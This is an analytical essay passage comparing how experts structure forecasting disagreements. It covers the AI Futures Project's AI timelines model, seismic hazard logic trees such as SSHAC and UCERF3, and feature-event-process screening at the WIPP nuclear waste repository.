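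By the participants' own forecasts, faster AI progress would do little to settle their disagreement about risk. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12% whether or not AI met the study's test of coding ability by 2030. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, the sceptics' median would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%, and the concerned participants' median would be 20% instead of 24%. Underestimating progress is a stronger reason to doubt the sceptics' date of 2450 than their view that killing everyone would be very hard.

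Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much an accurate forecast of AI in 2030 should increase trust in the same person's forecast for 2100. The data can still help test whether people update as they said they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. Once a question resolves, researchers can ask the same people for a new risk estimate and compare it with the one they predicted in 2023.

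## One timelines model with two sets of assumptions

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were among the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers. They now work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. They use the same model to forecast when AI will take over programming, but with different inputs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030.

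Different inputs explain less than half of the gap between the forecasts, at least those of December 2025, because Lifland also adjusts the model's output by hand. This makes the disagreement harder to trace to particular inputs, even though the forecasts share a model.

### From task lengths to a date

The model's first milestone is the automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. To estimate when this will happen, the model relies on METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes successfully 80% of the time. Each forecaster supplies three main inputs about it:

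- how long the horizon currently takes to double
- whether each doubling takes more or less time than the one before
- how long a horizon an automated coder would need.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) outlines the model, and the discussion under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the same post, explains how the inputs combine. The model first relates time horizons to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, *S*. It then extends the trend to the required time horizon to find how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Finally, it fits a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve has to match how much AI helps programmers today and reach 100% at the level an automated coder needs.

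This last step creates a feedback loop, because AI that can code speeds up the research that improves AI:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth of *S* = *S*¹⁻ᵝ × research effort.

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and computing power for experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better.

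Once AI has automated coding, progress depends mostly on how quickly its research taste improves. If taste improves fast enough relative to β, each doubling of the research speed-up takes less time than the last, even without more computing power. This happened in 38% of the simulations that used Lifland's December 2025 inputs. In his median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

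The three horizon inputs affect the result mainly through one number, the effective compute that an automated coder needs. One of the model's developers showed this with two test runs. In the first, each doubling took 99% as long as the last, and the model put the automated coder in January 2040 and superintelligence in March 2044. The second run instead lengthened the current doubling time to 9.5 months and gave nearly the same dates, December 2039 and February 2044. A registry can therefore list these inputs as separate cruxes but should attach them to the same model event.

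### Where the two-year gap comes from

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---:|---:|
| Current doubling time (April 2026) | 4 months | 4.5 months |
| Horizon required of an automated coder | 1 year | About 125 years |
| How quickly research taste improves (August 2026) | 3 | 2.3 |
| Change made outside the model (December 2025) | None to the median | About 1.5 years later |
| Median date for an automated coder (April 2026) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

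Lifland's 125-year figure dates from December, and the April update reports no change to it. The research taste figures mostly affect what happens after the automated coder arrives.

The December forecasts allow a rough breakdown of the gap between the two medians, which the project's updates do not provide. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model gave a median of late 2029, which he kept. Lifland's inputs gave late 2030, but he moved his median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The inputs therefore account for about one year of the gap and his adjustment for about a year and a half. (The April update gives his earlier median as early 2032, which makes the adjustment smaller but still more than half of the gap.) A tornado diagram of the model's inputs would not show this adjustment, because he made it outside the model.

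One man's required horizon is 125 times the other's. How much this difference matters depends on whether doublings speed up. If the horizon was one hour in early 2026 and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching a one-year horizon takes 11 doublings and reaching 125 years takes 18. The table shows how long each set of inputs would take, ignoring the feedback from AI research.

| Inputs | Every doubling takes the same time | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
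|---|---:|---:|
| Kokotajlo, December: 5.5 months, 3 years | 69 months | 40 months |
| Kokotajlo, April: 4 months, 1 year | 44 months | 27 months |
| Lifland, April: 4.5 months, 125 years | 81 months | 38 months |

With steady doublings, the two men's April inputs give dates 37 months apart. With accelerating doublings, the gap falls to 11 months, because the seven extra doublings that Lifland requires take little time. On a log scale, the required horizon accounts for 81% of the gap with steady doublings and 65% with accelerating ones, and the doubling time accounts for the rest.

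### What changed in April 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A registry could record the two main revisions like this:

| Field | Doubling time | Required horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Whose value | Kokotajlo and Lifland | Kokotajlo |
| Before | 5.5 months | 3 years |
| After | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) | 1 year |
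| Reason given | METR's revised measurements, results for new models, and further analysis of older results | The "impressiveness" of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Data or judgement | Both | Mostly judgement |
| Separate effect on the date | Not reported | Not reported |

In the simplified calculation, Kokotajlo's two revisions bring the date forward by an estimated 25 months if doublings are steady and 13 months if they accelerate. The shorter doubling time accounts for 70% of the change on a log scale in the first case and 82% in the second. New data therefore probably contributed to the larger part of his revision. But the data did not determine how much to shorten the doubling time, since one man chose 4 months and the other 4.5 from the same measurements.

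The change to the required horizon is harder to assess, because an impressive new model is not direct evidence of how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and the update does not explain the connection. Opus 4.6 would be relevant if it helped programmers more than its measured horizon suggested, because AI might then automate coding at a shorter horizon than Kokotajlo had thought. Opus 4.6 was also one of the new models behind the shorter doubling time, so a registry should record that one release affected two inputs.

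The project documented an earlier revision much better. With Lifland's median inputs, the model published alongside *AI 2027* had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, in January 2027. The December 2025 model predicted one in December 2031. AI Futures Project divided the five-year delay approximately as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---:|
| Less help from AI in research before the milestone | 2 years |
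| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs | 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of the total came from measured progress being slower than expected. The rest came from reconsidering the model's inputs and correcting its structure, which included fixing a bug. The structural changes moved the forecast more than switching between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's assumptions does.

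### Will the doublings speed up?

Whether each doubling takes less time than the last also affects the forecast more than anything the two men disagree about. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa notes that this input alone can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In December, switching from accelerating to steady doublings delayed Kokotajlo's date by five years, to 2034.

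Both men expect the trend to accelerate, mainly for a theoretical reason. They think AI will eventually outperform humans at coding tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. Steady doublings never reach infinity, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point.

The blogger titotal objected to the same feature in the project's earlier model, arguing that it had no empirical support. The project's forecasters agreed that more validation would be good, but replied that they could not get it without leaving out factors they considered important. Their theoretical argument is a reasonable case for a bend at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that it will be gradual. Time horizons grew faster after 2024, but Kokotajlo doubted in December that this was the predicted acceleration, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too and AI companies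 had begun expanding reinforcement learning at a rapid pace they could not sustain.

Holding the acceleration fixed in a sensitivity analysis would also make the current and required horizons look less important than they may be. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last and the first takes four months, even infinitely many doublings take only 40 months, so no requirement, however demanding, can push the date beyond that. Starting with a horizon a quarter as long would delay Kokotajlo's April date by only about two months, compared with eight months if every doubling took the same time.

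Kwa also questions what a horizon of several years means, since long projects differ from short ones in how much detail and feedback they involve. His alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It links effective compute directly to the share of AI research that AI can automate, without using time horizons. Kwa assumes this share never quite reaches 100%, and the model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The two inputs that delay this date most are β and the amount of extra capability needed to automate more tasks.

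Kwa's much simpler model gives a date in the same decade, which is somewhat reassuring. But he describes his inputs as educated guesses, drawn from other timelines models and from asking around, so the two models are not independent. They also predict different milestones.

### A more measurable crux

The developers replied to Kwa that the model uses time horizons only to set the effective compute an automated coder needs, and that other methods could also set this value. In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two such methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Each forecaster now weights the three methods, and uplift gets the most weight.

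A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The time until the automated coder is then

doubling time × log₂[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median inputs are a doubling time of 5 months, a required uplift of 20 and a current uplift of 2. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months. This is an improvement on using time horizons, where the forecasters' requirements differed by a factor of more than 100.

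The current uplift now matters more. The wait is 44 months if the uplift is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, and 13 months if it is 4, the average in an internal survey by Anthropic. Researchers can measure this crux, but the existing measurements differ. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees may have the opposite bias.

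All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. Kokotajlo based his estimate of 5 months partly on Lifland's opinion, and Lifland looked at the simple model's results before choosing his own uplift inputs. The project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views.

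The August forecasts were only slightly earlier than before, but the project clarified that they now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some forecasters were explicitly assuming none. Some of the earlier disagreement may therefore have come from forecasters answering different questions.

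In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a copy of the August post, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts were not converging. Lifland agreed that this was "somewhat concerning". Another reader asked about OpenAI's new model Astra, and one of the forecasters replied that it had not influenced the forecast, because the timelines model already assumes that more powerful systems will arrive every few months. In the comments on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, however, one of the forecasters said that clear evidence that METR's trend is bending upwards would move them towards much earlier dates.

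### From a date to a risk

The model's output is a date, and turning it into a probability of catastrophe takes further assumptions. Carlsmith's model includes timing only in its premise that advanced AI becomes feasible by 2070. In their reviews, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave this premise 77% and 65%, which accounts for about 45% of the gap between their products on a log scale. By December 2025, Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after 2085. The milestones differ, but both forecasts suggest a high probability for Carlsmith's premise. Most of the rest of the gap between their products comes from the disempowerment premise, which a timelines model does not cover.

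A difference of two years matters more if the risk depends on the arrival date. Suppose the risk is 30% if the automated coder arrives in 2028, and each further year of safety research reduces it by a twentieth. If the coder arrives in 2030, the risk is 27%.

Delay could also raise the risk. In the AI Futures Model, early arrival tends to go with faster progress afterwards, which would leave people less time to respond. Kokotajlo is not sure this is right, and suggests that a later automated coder might lead to extremely fast progress because companies would have far more computing power by then. If each year of delay instead raised the risk by a twentieth, an arrival in 2030 would bring it to 33%. Two people could then agree on the date and still disagree about whether a delay would make the world safer.

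## Logic trees in earthquake hazard analysis

Kokotajlo and Lifland put different inputs into a shared model and publish two dates. An engineer designing a nuclear power plant has to build it to one standard, even if the experts disagree. The engineer needs to know how often the ground at the site will shake harder than a given level. NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, the 2018 guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the frequencies of interest for plant design at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year. Nobody has records long enough to count such rare events at one site, so analysts calculate the frequency from models:

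frequency = Σ (yearly rate of an earthquake × chance that it shakes the site harder than the level).

The sum covers every earthquake that the models allow. Experts disagree about how large and frequent a fault's earthquakes are, and how strongly they shake the ground at a given distance.

A logic tree combines the rival models into one calculation. Each fork is a contested modelling choice, and each branch is an option that has a weight. A path through the tree takes one branch at every fork and produces one frequency. The forks represent ignorance about which model to use, while the calculation for each path includes randomness, such as the difference in shaking between two similar earthquakes. *Logic trees*, documentation for the hazard-calculation program OpenQuake, credits the idea to a 1984 paper by Kulkarni and colleagues.

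### A tree with four paths

Suppose a fault near a site produces one large earthquake a century on average, a yearly rate of 0.01. Experts give two models of ground motion, A and B, weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and give two models of the earthquake's magnitude weights of 0.5 each.

| Ground motion | Magnitude | Weight of path | Chance that the earthquake exceeds the level | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
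| A | Smaller | 0.35 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A | Larger | 0.35 | 2% | 2 in 10,000 |
| B | Smaller | 0.15 | 4% | 4 in 10,000 |
| B | Larger | 0.15 | 8% | 8 in 10,000 |

A path's weight is the product of the weights along it. The mean frequency, in units of 1 in 10,000, is

0.35 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.15 × 8 = 2.85.

To see which dispute matters more, the analyst assumes one is settled and leaves the other open. If ground-motion model A is right, the mean falls to 1.5, and if B is right, it rises to 6. Settling the magnitude dispute instead gives a mean of 1.9 or 3.8. The ground-motion dispute accounts for 76% of the variance between the paths, the magnitude dispute for 16%, and their interaction for 8%. If there is money for only one study, and both would cost about the same and are equally likely to succeed, the money should go to ground motion.

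This ranking depends on the weights as well as the models. If the experts gave model B a weight of only 1%, the magnitude dispute would account for more of the variance, although B would still quadruple the frequency if it were right. A tornado diagram that plots only the result of each branch would not show this change. An example in NRC avoids this problem by drawing larger symbols for branches with larger weights.

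### Separating advocates from evaluators

In the 1980s, two large studies estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States. Their mean results differed significantly, and so did the judgements of the experts within each study. The NRC, the Department of Energy and the power industry's research institute responded by sponsoring the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published a procedure for such studies in 1997. The 2018 guidance updates that procedure. Under it, the people who argue for a model do not decide the model's weight, which is the feature most useful to other fields.

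| Role | Task |
|---|---|
| Resource expert | Presents data impartially, including their limitations |
| Proponent expert | Argues for a particular model and defends it |
| Technical integration team | Questions both kinds of expert, chooses the models and sets the weights |
| Hazard analyst | Runs the calculations |
| Peer review panel | Checks throughout the project that the team has considered all the relevant evidence and justified its choices |

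In Open Philanthropy's review of Carlsmith's report, by contrast, each reviewer both argued for a view and supplied the probabilities. SSHAC lets a member of the integration team act temporarily as a proponent, as long as everyone present knows. According to the NRC, this has worked well because people who switched roles were willing to point out weaknesses in their own models, and some proposed that the team reject those models.

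The larger SSHAC studies need at least three workshops. The team does most of its model-building between them.

The first workshop covers the issues that matter most and the data available on them. The hazard analyst may run a sensitivity analysis beforehand, using existing models, so the team knows which data to look for. The results can also redirect fieldwork. If the uncertainty comes mainly from how the site responds to shaking, the team might recommend drilling boreholes to measure how fast seismic waves travel through the ground. If it comes mainly from a fault's history, dating old deposits might be a better use of the money. NRC warns that new data can also show the earlier uncertainty estimate was too small.

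At this stage the analyst should show the results only as ratios to a base case. Experts who saw the actual hazard might become attached to it and adjust their models too little when new evidence arrived. The same precaution would suit AI timelines models. A chart of ratios could show forecasters such as Lifland which inputs matter without revealing the predicted date.

At the second workshop, proponents of rival models debate them in front of the team. The team then builds a preliminary tree, and the analyst calculates the hazard from it. At the third workshop, the team sees these results and defends its tree. The reviewers only observe the first two workshops, but at the third they can question the team directly. They have to judge whether the team has justified its choices, even if they would have chosen differently.

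### What goes into the tree

The team aims to represent the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". The center is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs from the lowest defensible value to the highest. NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can show whether a team has succeeded. Confidence in the result comes from following the procedure and from the reviewers' endorsement. This is a weakness, because a careful team can follow every step and still choose poor weights, and the shaking being estimated is so uncommon that earthquakes at the site will rarely reveal the mistake.

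The guidance also tells teams not to include an indefensible model with a low weight just to satisfy everyone. In the invented tree, adding a path with a 1% weight and a frequency of 100 in 10,000 would raise the mean by a third, from 2.85 to 3.82. But teams can also make the range too narrow, because people tend to underestimate their own ignorance and the published models may not cover every reasonable possibility. Deciding which models are defensible can therefore matter as much as setting the weights.

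The final report has to explain every branch and weight, including why the team rejected other models, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation. A shorter hazard input document gives the analyst the forks, branches and weights without the reasons for them. The same division would suit a registry of cruxes, since the person running a risk model needs exact values and a critic needs the arguments.

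The NRC also sets out how to decide whether an old study is still adequate. A small team carries out a simple new study using the latest evidence and compares it with the old one. The sponsor can then keep the old study, revise part of it or replace it. In 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked the owners of every operating US nuclear plant for information about its hazards, and they re-evaluated the earthquake hazard with SSHAC studies.

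SSHAC studies come in four levels of complexity. At Level 3, each team builds one tree together. At Level 4, each expert builds a separate tree and a facilitator combines them, which can produce an enormous number of paths. PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of Swiss nuclear plant sites, had 10²⁶ paths. A computer that evaluated a billion paths a second would need about three billion years to finish. Even a tree this large can cover too narrow a range, because many of its paths may give nearly the same answer.

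### California's 1,440 paths

The third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3) estimates how often earthquakes of different sizes will occur across the state. *Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, Version 3 (UCERF3)* (Field, Biasi and colleagues, 2013) describes the version that ignores how long ago each fault last ruptured, which has a logic tree with seven forks. The effects below come from a summary in *Trimming the UCERF3-TD Logic Tree* (Porter, Milner and Field). They refer to the level of shaking that a place has a 2% chance of exceeding in 50 years, or about 4 in 10,000 per year.

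| Fork | Branches | Effect on the level of shaking |
|---|---:|---|
| Geometry of the larger faults | 2 | No figure given |
| How fast each fault slips | 4 | 25% across many large regions |
| How magnitude depends on the size of the rupture | 5 | 12% across many large regions |
| How slip varies along a rupture | 2 | 12% in about five small areas |
| Total rate of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more | 3 | 5%, mostly away from cities |
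| Largest magnitude away from mapped faults | 3 | Almost none |
| Where earthquakes occur away from mapped faults | 2 | 25%, mostly away from cities |

Multiplying the number of branches at each fork gives 1,440 paths. The largest weight on any path is only 0.36%, so no single set of choices comes close to representing the whole forecast. *Covariance Analysis of the UCERF3-TI Logic Tree* (Santa Maria, Vazquez and Jordan, 2020) points out that the weights at each fork are the same whichever branches came before. This makes the tree much easier to specify than one with conditional weights, but it also means choosing one model never makes another more or less likely.

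The US Geological Survey (USGS) measures a branch's effect by comparing the shaking implied by the paths that contain it with the shaking implied by the full tree. The fork on fault geometry has two branches, each contained in 720 paths. The calculation is the same as settling one dispute in the invented tree, but USGS repeats it for every place on a map because a fork can matter a great deal in one region and hardly at all in another.

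### Which forks matter to an insurer

Porter and colleagues asked which forks matter to an insurer with houses across California. They used a later version of UCERF3 with an eighth fork, for how the time since a fault's last rupture affects the chance of another. They also added three forks about ground motion:

- two maps of how stiff the soil is
- five equations for the strength of the shaking
- three levels of extra uncertainty about those equations.

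The full tree has 172,800 paths, and the losses they predict can be off by a factor of three in either direction. A large earthquake could ruin an insurer that buys only a third of the reinsurance it needs. If an insurer buys three times what it needs, it would have to double its premiums and could fail because its customers leave.

The portfolio had a replacement cost of $483 billion and resembled that of the state's largest earthquake insurer for homes. Porter and colleagues replaced one fork at a time with a single branch, as long as this barely changed the distribution of large losses. For the loss with a yearly chance of 1 in 250, they reduced the tree to 15 paths. A calculation that would have taken a supercomputer 24 hours now takes moments.

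None of UCERF3's own eight forks remained. The only two left were the choice of ground-motion equation and the extra uncertainty about it. For this insurer, those two, which UCERF3 does not cover, matter more than the disputes it uses 1,440 paths to represent.

Disputes about faults may still matter despite that result. A statewide portfolio adds up losses from many places, so a model that predicts more shaking in one region and less in another may leave the total almost unchanged. Such differences can't offset each other at a single power plant. The fork on how fast faults slip also had to stay in the tree for losses with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, 1 in 400 or 1 in 2,500, but not for 1 in 250 or 1 in 550. This pattern suggests that it was close to the cut-off. Porter and colleagues include it among the four forks they consider most worth studying, along with the two about ground motion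 and the one about where earthquakes occur away from mapped faults.

One of Porter and colleagues' checks becomes weaker as the tree shrinks. It compares the cumulative distributions of losses from the full and reduced trees, and when the reduced tree has 15 paths, the two can differ by up to 42 percentage points and still pass. But they also set a stricter condition, requiring the mean and relative spread of the losses to stay within 5% of their original values.

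NRC discourages this kind of pruning for studies of nuclear sites because the experts may no longer recognise the simplified tree as their own. It also warns that a fork with little effect by itself may matter in combination with others. Porter and colleagues address the second problem by testing each new cut on the tree that remains after the earlier ones, but this requires running all 172,800 paths first. An earlier project listed by SCEC, the Southern California Earthquake Center, used a tornado diagram to look for the forks that matter most to average yearly losses. Porter and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such a diagram would reliably pick out the same forks without the full calculation.

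The extra uncertainty about ground motion was the only fork that Porter and colleagues could never remove. Modellers added it because the teams that developed the ground-motion equations had worked together and shared some of their analyses, so the equations probably agree with one another more than they should. Porter and colleagues trust this fork least, because they think it may be badly formulated and have an unjustified influence on the results. The sensitivity analysis therefore identified a fork that matters in the model, but collecting better earthquake data may not be the best way to improve it.

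### What a weight means

The NRC describes a weight as the team's relative confidence in a branch, and notes that calculating the mean hazard involves treating the weights as probabilities. Whether this is legitimate has been disputed since at least 2005.

If the weights are probabilities that each model is true, the branches at a fork must be exclusive, meaning no two can both be true, and exhaustive, meaning one must be true. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real trees meet these conditions.

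Overlapping models can distort the result. Suppose the experts in the invented tree weight every ground-motion model equally. With A and B alone, the mean is 3.75 in 10,000. If another team then publishes a near copy of A, and each of the three models gets a weight of one third, the mean falls to 3 in 10,000 even though there is no new evidence about earthquakes.

Trees can also omit possibilities. Field and colleagues list the key assumptions behind UCERF3 and state that most are represented in the tree, at least implicitly or partially, which leaves some out entirely.

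Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the rules of probability are an obstacle only for people who think a branch represents a "true" model. A weight could instead be the probability that a model is the best one in the tree. Exactly one model is the best, apart from ties, so the branches are exclusive and exhaustive. This makes the weights consistent but weakens the link between the mean and the real hazard. If every model in the tree underestimates the shaking, one of them is still the best, and the mean is still too low.

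Bommer (2012), in *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, argues that a logic tree's branches and weights must together represent an underlying continuous distribution. Several projects have done this by starting with one "backbone" model of ground motion and scaling it up and down. The weights then apply to different strengths of shaking rather than to different teams' published models. A near copy of an existing model no longer gets its own weight, and a reviewer can easily see whether the range of shaking is too narrow.

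The backbone approach is probably better for estimating the total hazard, but it can hide the reasons for a disagreement. A branch that predicts 30% more shaking might combine a dispute about the earthquake with one about the local rock. NRC warns that once a team merges forks, sensitivity analysis can no longer measure their separate effects. Someone looking for cruxes would need to keep the original forks as well. Scaling is also harder to apply to choices without a natural order, such as which of two fault maps to use. Seven of the 11 forks in the California insurance study are choices like this.

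Taroni, Marzocchi and Selva (2014), in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, argue that logic trees have conceptual and practical drawbacks, and they also consider ensemble models. An ensemble treats the available models as a sample of those that scientists could have built, so it doesn't require a complete set of models. It still needs to account for similarity between models, because ten similar models provide much less information than ten independent ones.

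### Mean or median hazard

Analysts also disagree about which number to take from the finished tree. The invented tree has a mean of 2.85 in 10,000 and a median of 2 in 10,000. If the weights are probabilities, the mean is the overall chance of strong shaking in a year, for the same reason that the mean was the right summary of a distribution over AI risks.

The mean is often criticized because it depends heavily on unlikely branches with high results. Cutting the weight of model B from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the mean to 1.95 but leaves the median at 2. Experts can seldom justify choosing one such weight over another, so a stable median is attractive. But the median is stable partly because it doesn't depend on how high the results on the high branches are. With the weight at 0.3, if both of model B's frequencies were ten times higher, the mean would be about 19 and the median would still be 2.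 A regulator deciding how strong to make a reactor building should not ignore a 30% weight on such results.

Some analysts prefer a high percentile, such as the 85th, which is 4 in 10,000 in the invented tree. This makes the degree of caution explicit, whereas the mean can fall at a different percentile in every study. But if the weights are too arbitrary to support a mean, they are also too arbitrary to support any percentile, including the median, because calculating a percentile means adding up the weights of the paths.

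The NRC asks for the mean hazard together with the 5th, 15th, 50th, 85th and 95th percentiles. This is a good rule for any model with disputed branches. A mean far above the median is a sign that a few high branches produce much of the estimated hazard, and the documentation shows which branches they are and who assigned their weights.

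## Catalogues of assumptions in nuclear safety

A logic tree can assign weights only to the disputes that someone has included as branches. Planners of underground repositories for radioactive waste first catalogue everything that could affect the site over thousands of years, and they record why they leave out any item from their calculations. Reactor engineers use a shorter list, which covers the doubtful assumptions in their risk models. Both lists resemble a registry of cruxes, and regulators rely on both when they make decisions.

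### The international list

The entries in a repository catalogue are features, events and processes (FEPs). A layer of rock is a feature, an earthquake is an event and corrosion is a process. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) released its first FEP database in 2000. The database contained an international list and eight lists from national projects, and it mapped each project item to one or more items on the international list. By 2006 it contained 11 project lists.

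NEA's *International Features, Events and Processes (IFEP) List for the Deep Geological Disposal* (2024) is the current edition, revised after a comparison with a Swedish catalogue. Planners can check it for items missing from their own list, then decide whether each is irrelevant to their site or an oversight. Like the MIT AI Risk Repository, it records what might matter, but not how much it matters or who disagrees. Each project has to make those judgements for its own site.

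### Screening at a repository in New Mexico

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) near Carlsbad, New Mexico. Workers there bury plutonium-contaminated tools, rags, sludge and other debris from defence work in a layer of salt about 655 metres underground. The salt slowly creeps inwards and will eventually encase the waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first certified the site in 1998 and must recertify it periodically. EPA rules require DOE to identify everything that may affect the site in the 10,000 years after closure, state which items its calculations include, and explain why it left out the others.

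DOE's *Appendix SCR-2019 Feature, Event, and Process Screening for PA* (2019) traces the catalogue to a Swedish regulator's compilation, which drew on nine earlier studies. EPA (1998) refers to an initial list of 1,200 items. DOE removed duplicates and anything irrelevant to WIPP, such as copper canisters, and merged many of the rest, so that smoking, showers and household dust all became part of "Inhalation". This left 237 items in 1996. The list had 235 in 2004 and has had 245 in every recertification application since 2009.

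DOE then classifies each item:

| Decision | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Out by regulation | EPA's rules exclude it | Techniques for extracting a resource after somebody has drilled a borehole |
| Out by probability | Less than 1 chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years | New geological faults |
| Out by consequence | Leaving it out would barely change the releases, or would overstate them | Changes in regional stress |
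| In, undisturbed | Matters even if nobody drills into the site | The layers of rock |
| In, disturbed | Matters only if people later drill or mine there | Underground reservoirs of brine |

DOE acknowledges that it could not estimate a meaningful probability for most of the items it excluded under the probability test, so it gave a qualitative argument instead. If there is no evidence that a natural event has ever happened in the surrounding Delaware Basin, DOE treats its probability as zero.

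Analysts combine the items that remain into scenarios. *Screening, combining and tracking features, events and processes in WIPP performance assessments* describes how they track these early decisions through the modelling so that a reader can trace a calculated release back to the catalogue.

### From an abandoned borehole to a release

In *Criteria for the Certification and Recertification* (2022), which recertified WIPP for the fourth time, EPA expects no releases unless someone drills into the repository. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from people who drill for oil, gas or minerals without knowing the waste is there. The drill could bring up solid waste directly, gas pressure could force out more, and contaminated brine could rise to the surface. Brine could also leak from the borehole into a higher layer of rock and flow sideways out of the site.

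DOE's catalogue lists fluid flow through boreholes among its human-induced items. Drillers must plug a hole before abandoning it, and the model assumes that nothing escapes through a hole with one continuous plug. The share of future boreholes with such a plug is therefore an input to the calculation.

For the 2014 application, DOE put the share of boreholes with continuous plugs at 4%, based on abandoned boreholes across the New Mexico part of the basin. For 2019 it used 40%, partly because it now counted only boreholes in a smaller area where companies can lease land to mine potash. WIPP lies inside that area, and the rules there require continuous plugs where there are known potash reserves. EPA objected that drillers can get a waiver where the potash is not worth mining, and that DOE itself had found in 1996 that this was true at the repository. EPA also pointed out that DOE had ignored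 relevant boreholes just outside the area.

The 40% was a fair summary of the records for the smaller area, where about 60% of the boreholes plugged since 1988 have no continuous plug. The two agencies disagreed about which past boreholes best resemble future ones. People who use "outside views" of AI disagree in the same way about which historical cases to compare it with.

EPA put the old method back into DOE's model to see what difference it made. The results are in "EPA units", which measure releases against a limit based on the amount of waste in the repository. Over 10,000 years, the chance of releasing more than 1 unit must be at most 1 in 10, and the chance of releasing more than 10 units must be at most 1 in 1,000. EPA also tested changes to the chemistry, including the amount of radioactive material carried by colloids (tiny particles suspended in the brine).

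| Assumptions | Release at a 1 in 10 chance | Release at a 1 in 1,000 chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| DOE's 2019 calculation | 0.069 | 0.75 |
| Old method for borehole plugs | 0.079 | 0.90 |
| EPA's values for how much material dissolves | 0.078 | 1.19 |
| The same, with EPA's values for colloids | 0.095 | 1.24 |
| The same, with EPA's view of plutonium's chemical state | 0.117 | 1.52 |
| All of these changes, including the plugs | 0.167 | 1.77 |
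| *Limit* | 1 | 10 |

The old method for plugs raises the two estimated releases by 16% and 19%, but both stay below a tenth of the limit, so the disagreement affected the estimates but not the decision.

The combined run is more informative because the changes reinforce one another. At the 1 in 10 level, changing only the plugs adds 0.011 units and changing only the chemistry adds 0.048, but changing both adds 0.098, about two thirds more than the sum. One likely reason is that more open boreholes give the brine more ways out, while the new chemistry puts more plutonium in the brine. If EPA had only tested the changes separately, it would have underestimated their joint effect. But even the combined releases are less than a fifth of the limits.

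All these runs include a deliberately pessimistic assumption. DOE had abandoned part of the site after an accident, and it modelled the empty tunnels as staying open for 10,000 years, although the salt will close them. EPA considered this physically unrealistic but checked that it overstated the releases. Such an assumption is useful for showing that a site meets a limit, but it is less suitable for ranking cruxes, because pessimism about one input can change how much the others seem to matter.

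### Reopening a decision

For the 2019 application, DOE reviewed all 245 items, updated 84 with new information and changed its decision on four. Two of the four remained excluded, but now because including them would only lower the releases. DOE dropped another of the four, the decay of the barriers that close off filled sections, because it now builds those barriers from salt.

The only excluded item that DOE later included was the gas produced when radiation splits the water in brine. DOE had previously judged the amount too small to matter, but then it added six tonnes of surplus plutonium to the planned waste and lowered its estimate of how much gas microbes would produce. Gas raises the pressure underground, which drives every main release route except waste dislodged by the drill itself. The physics was the same, but the earlier exclusion had relied on the old waste inventory. A registry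 should therefore link each exclusion to the facts it relies on, so that a change in any of them prompts a review.

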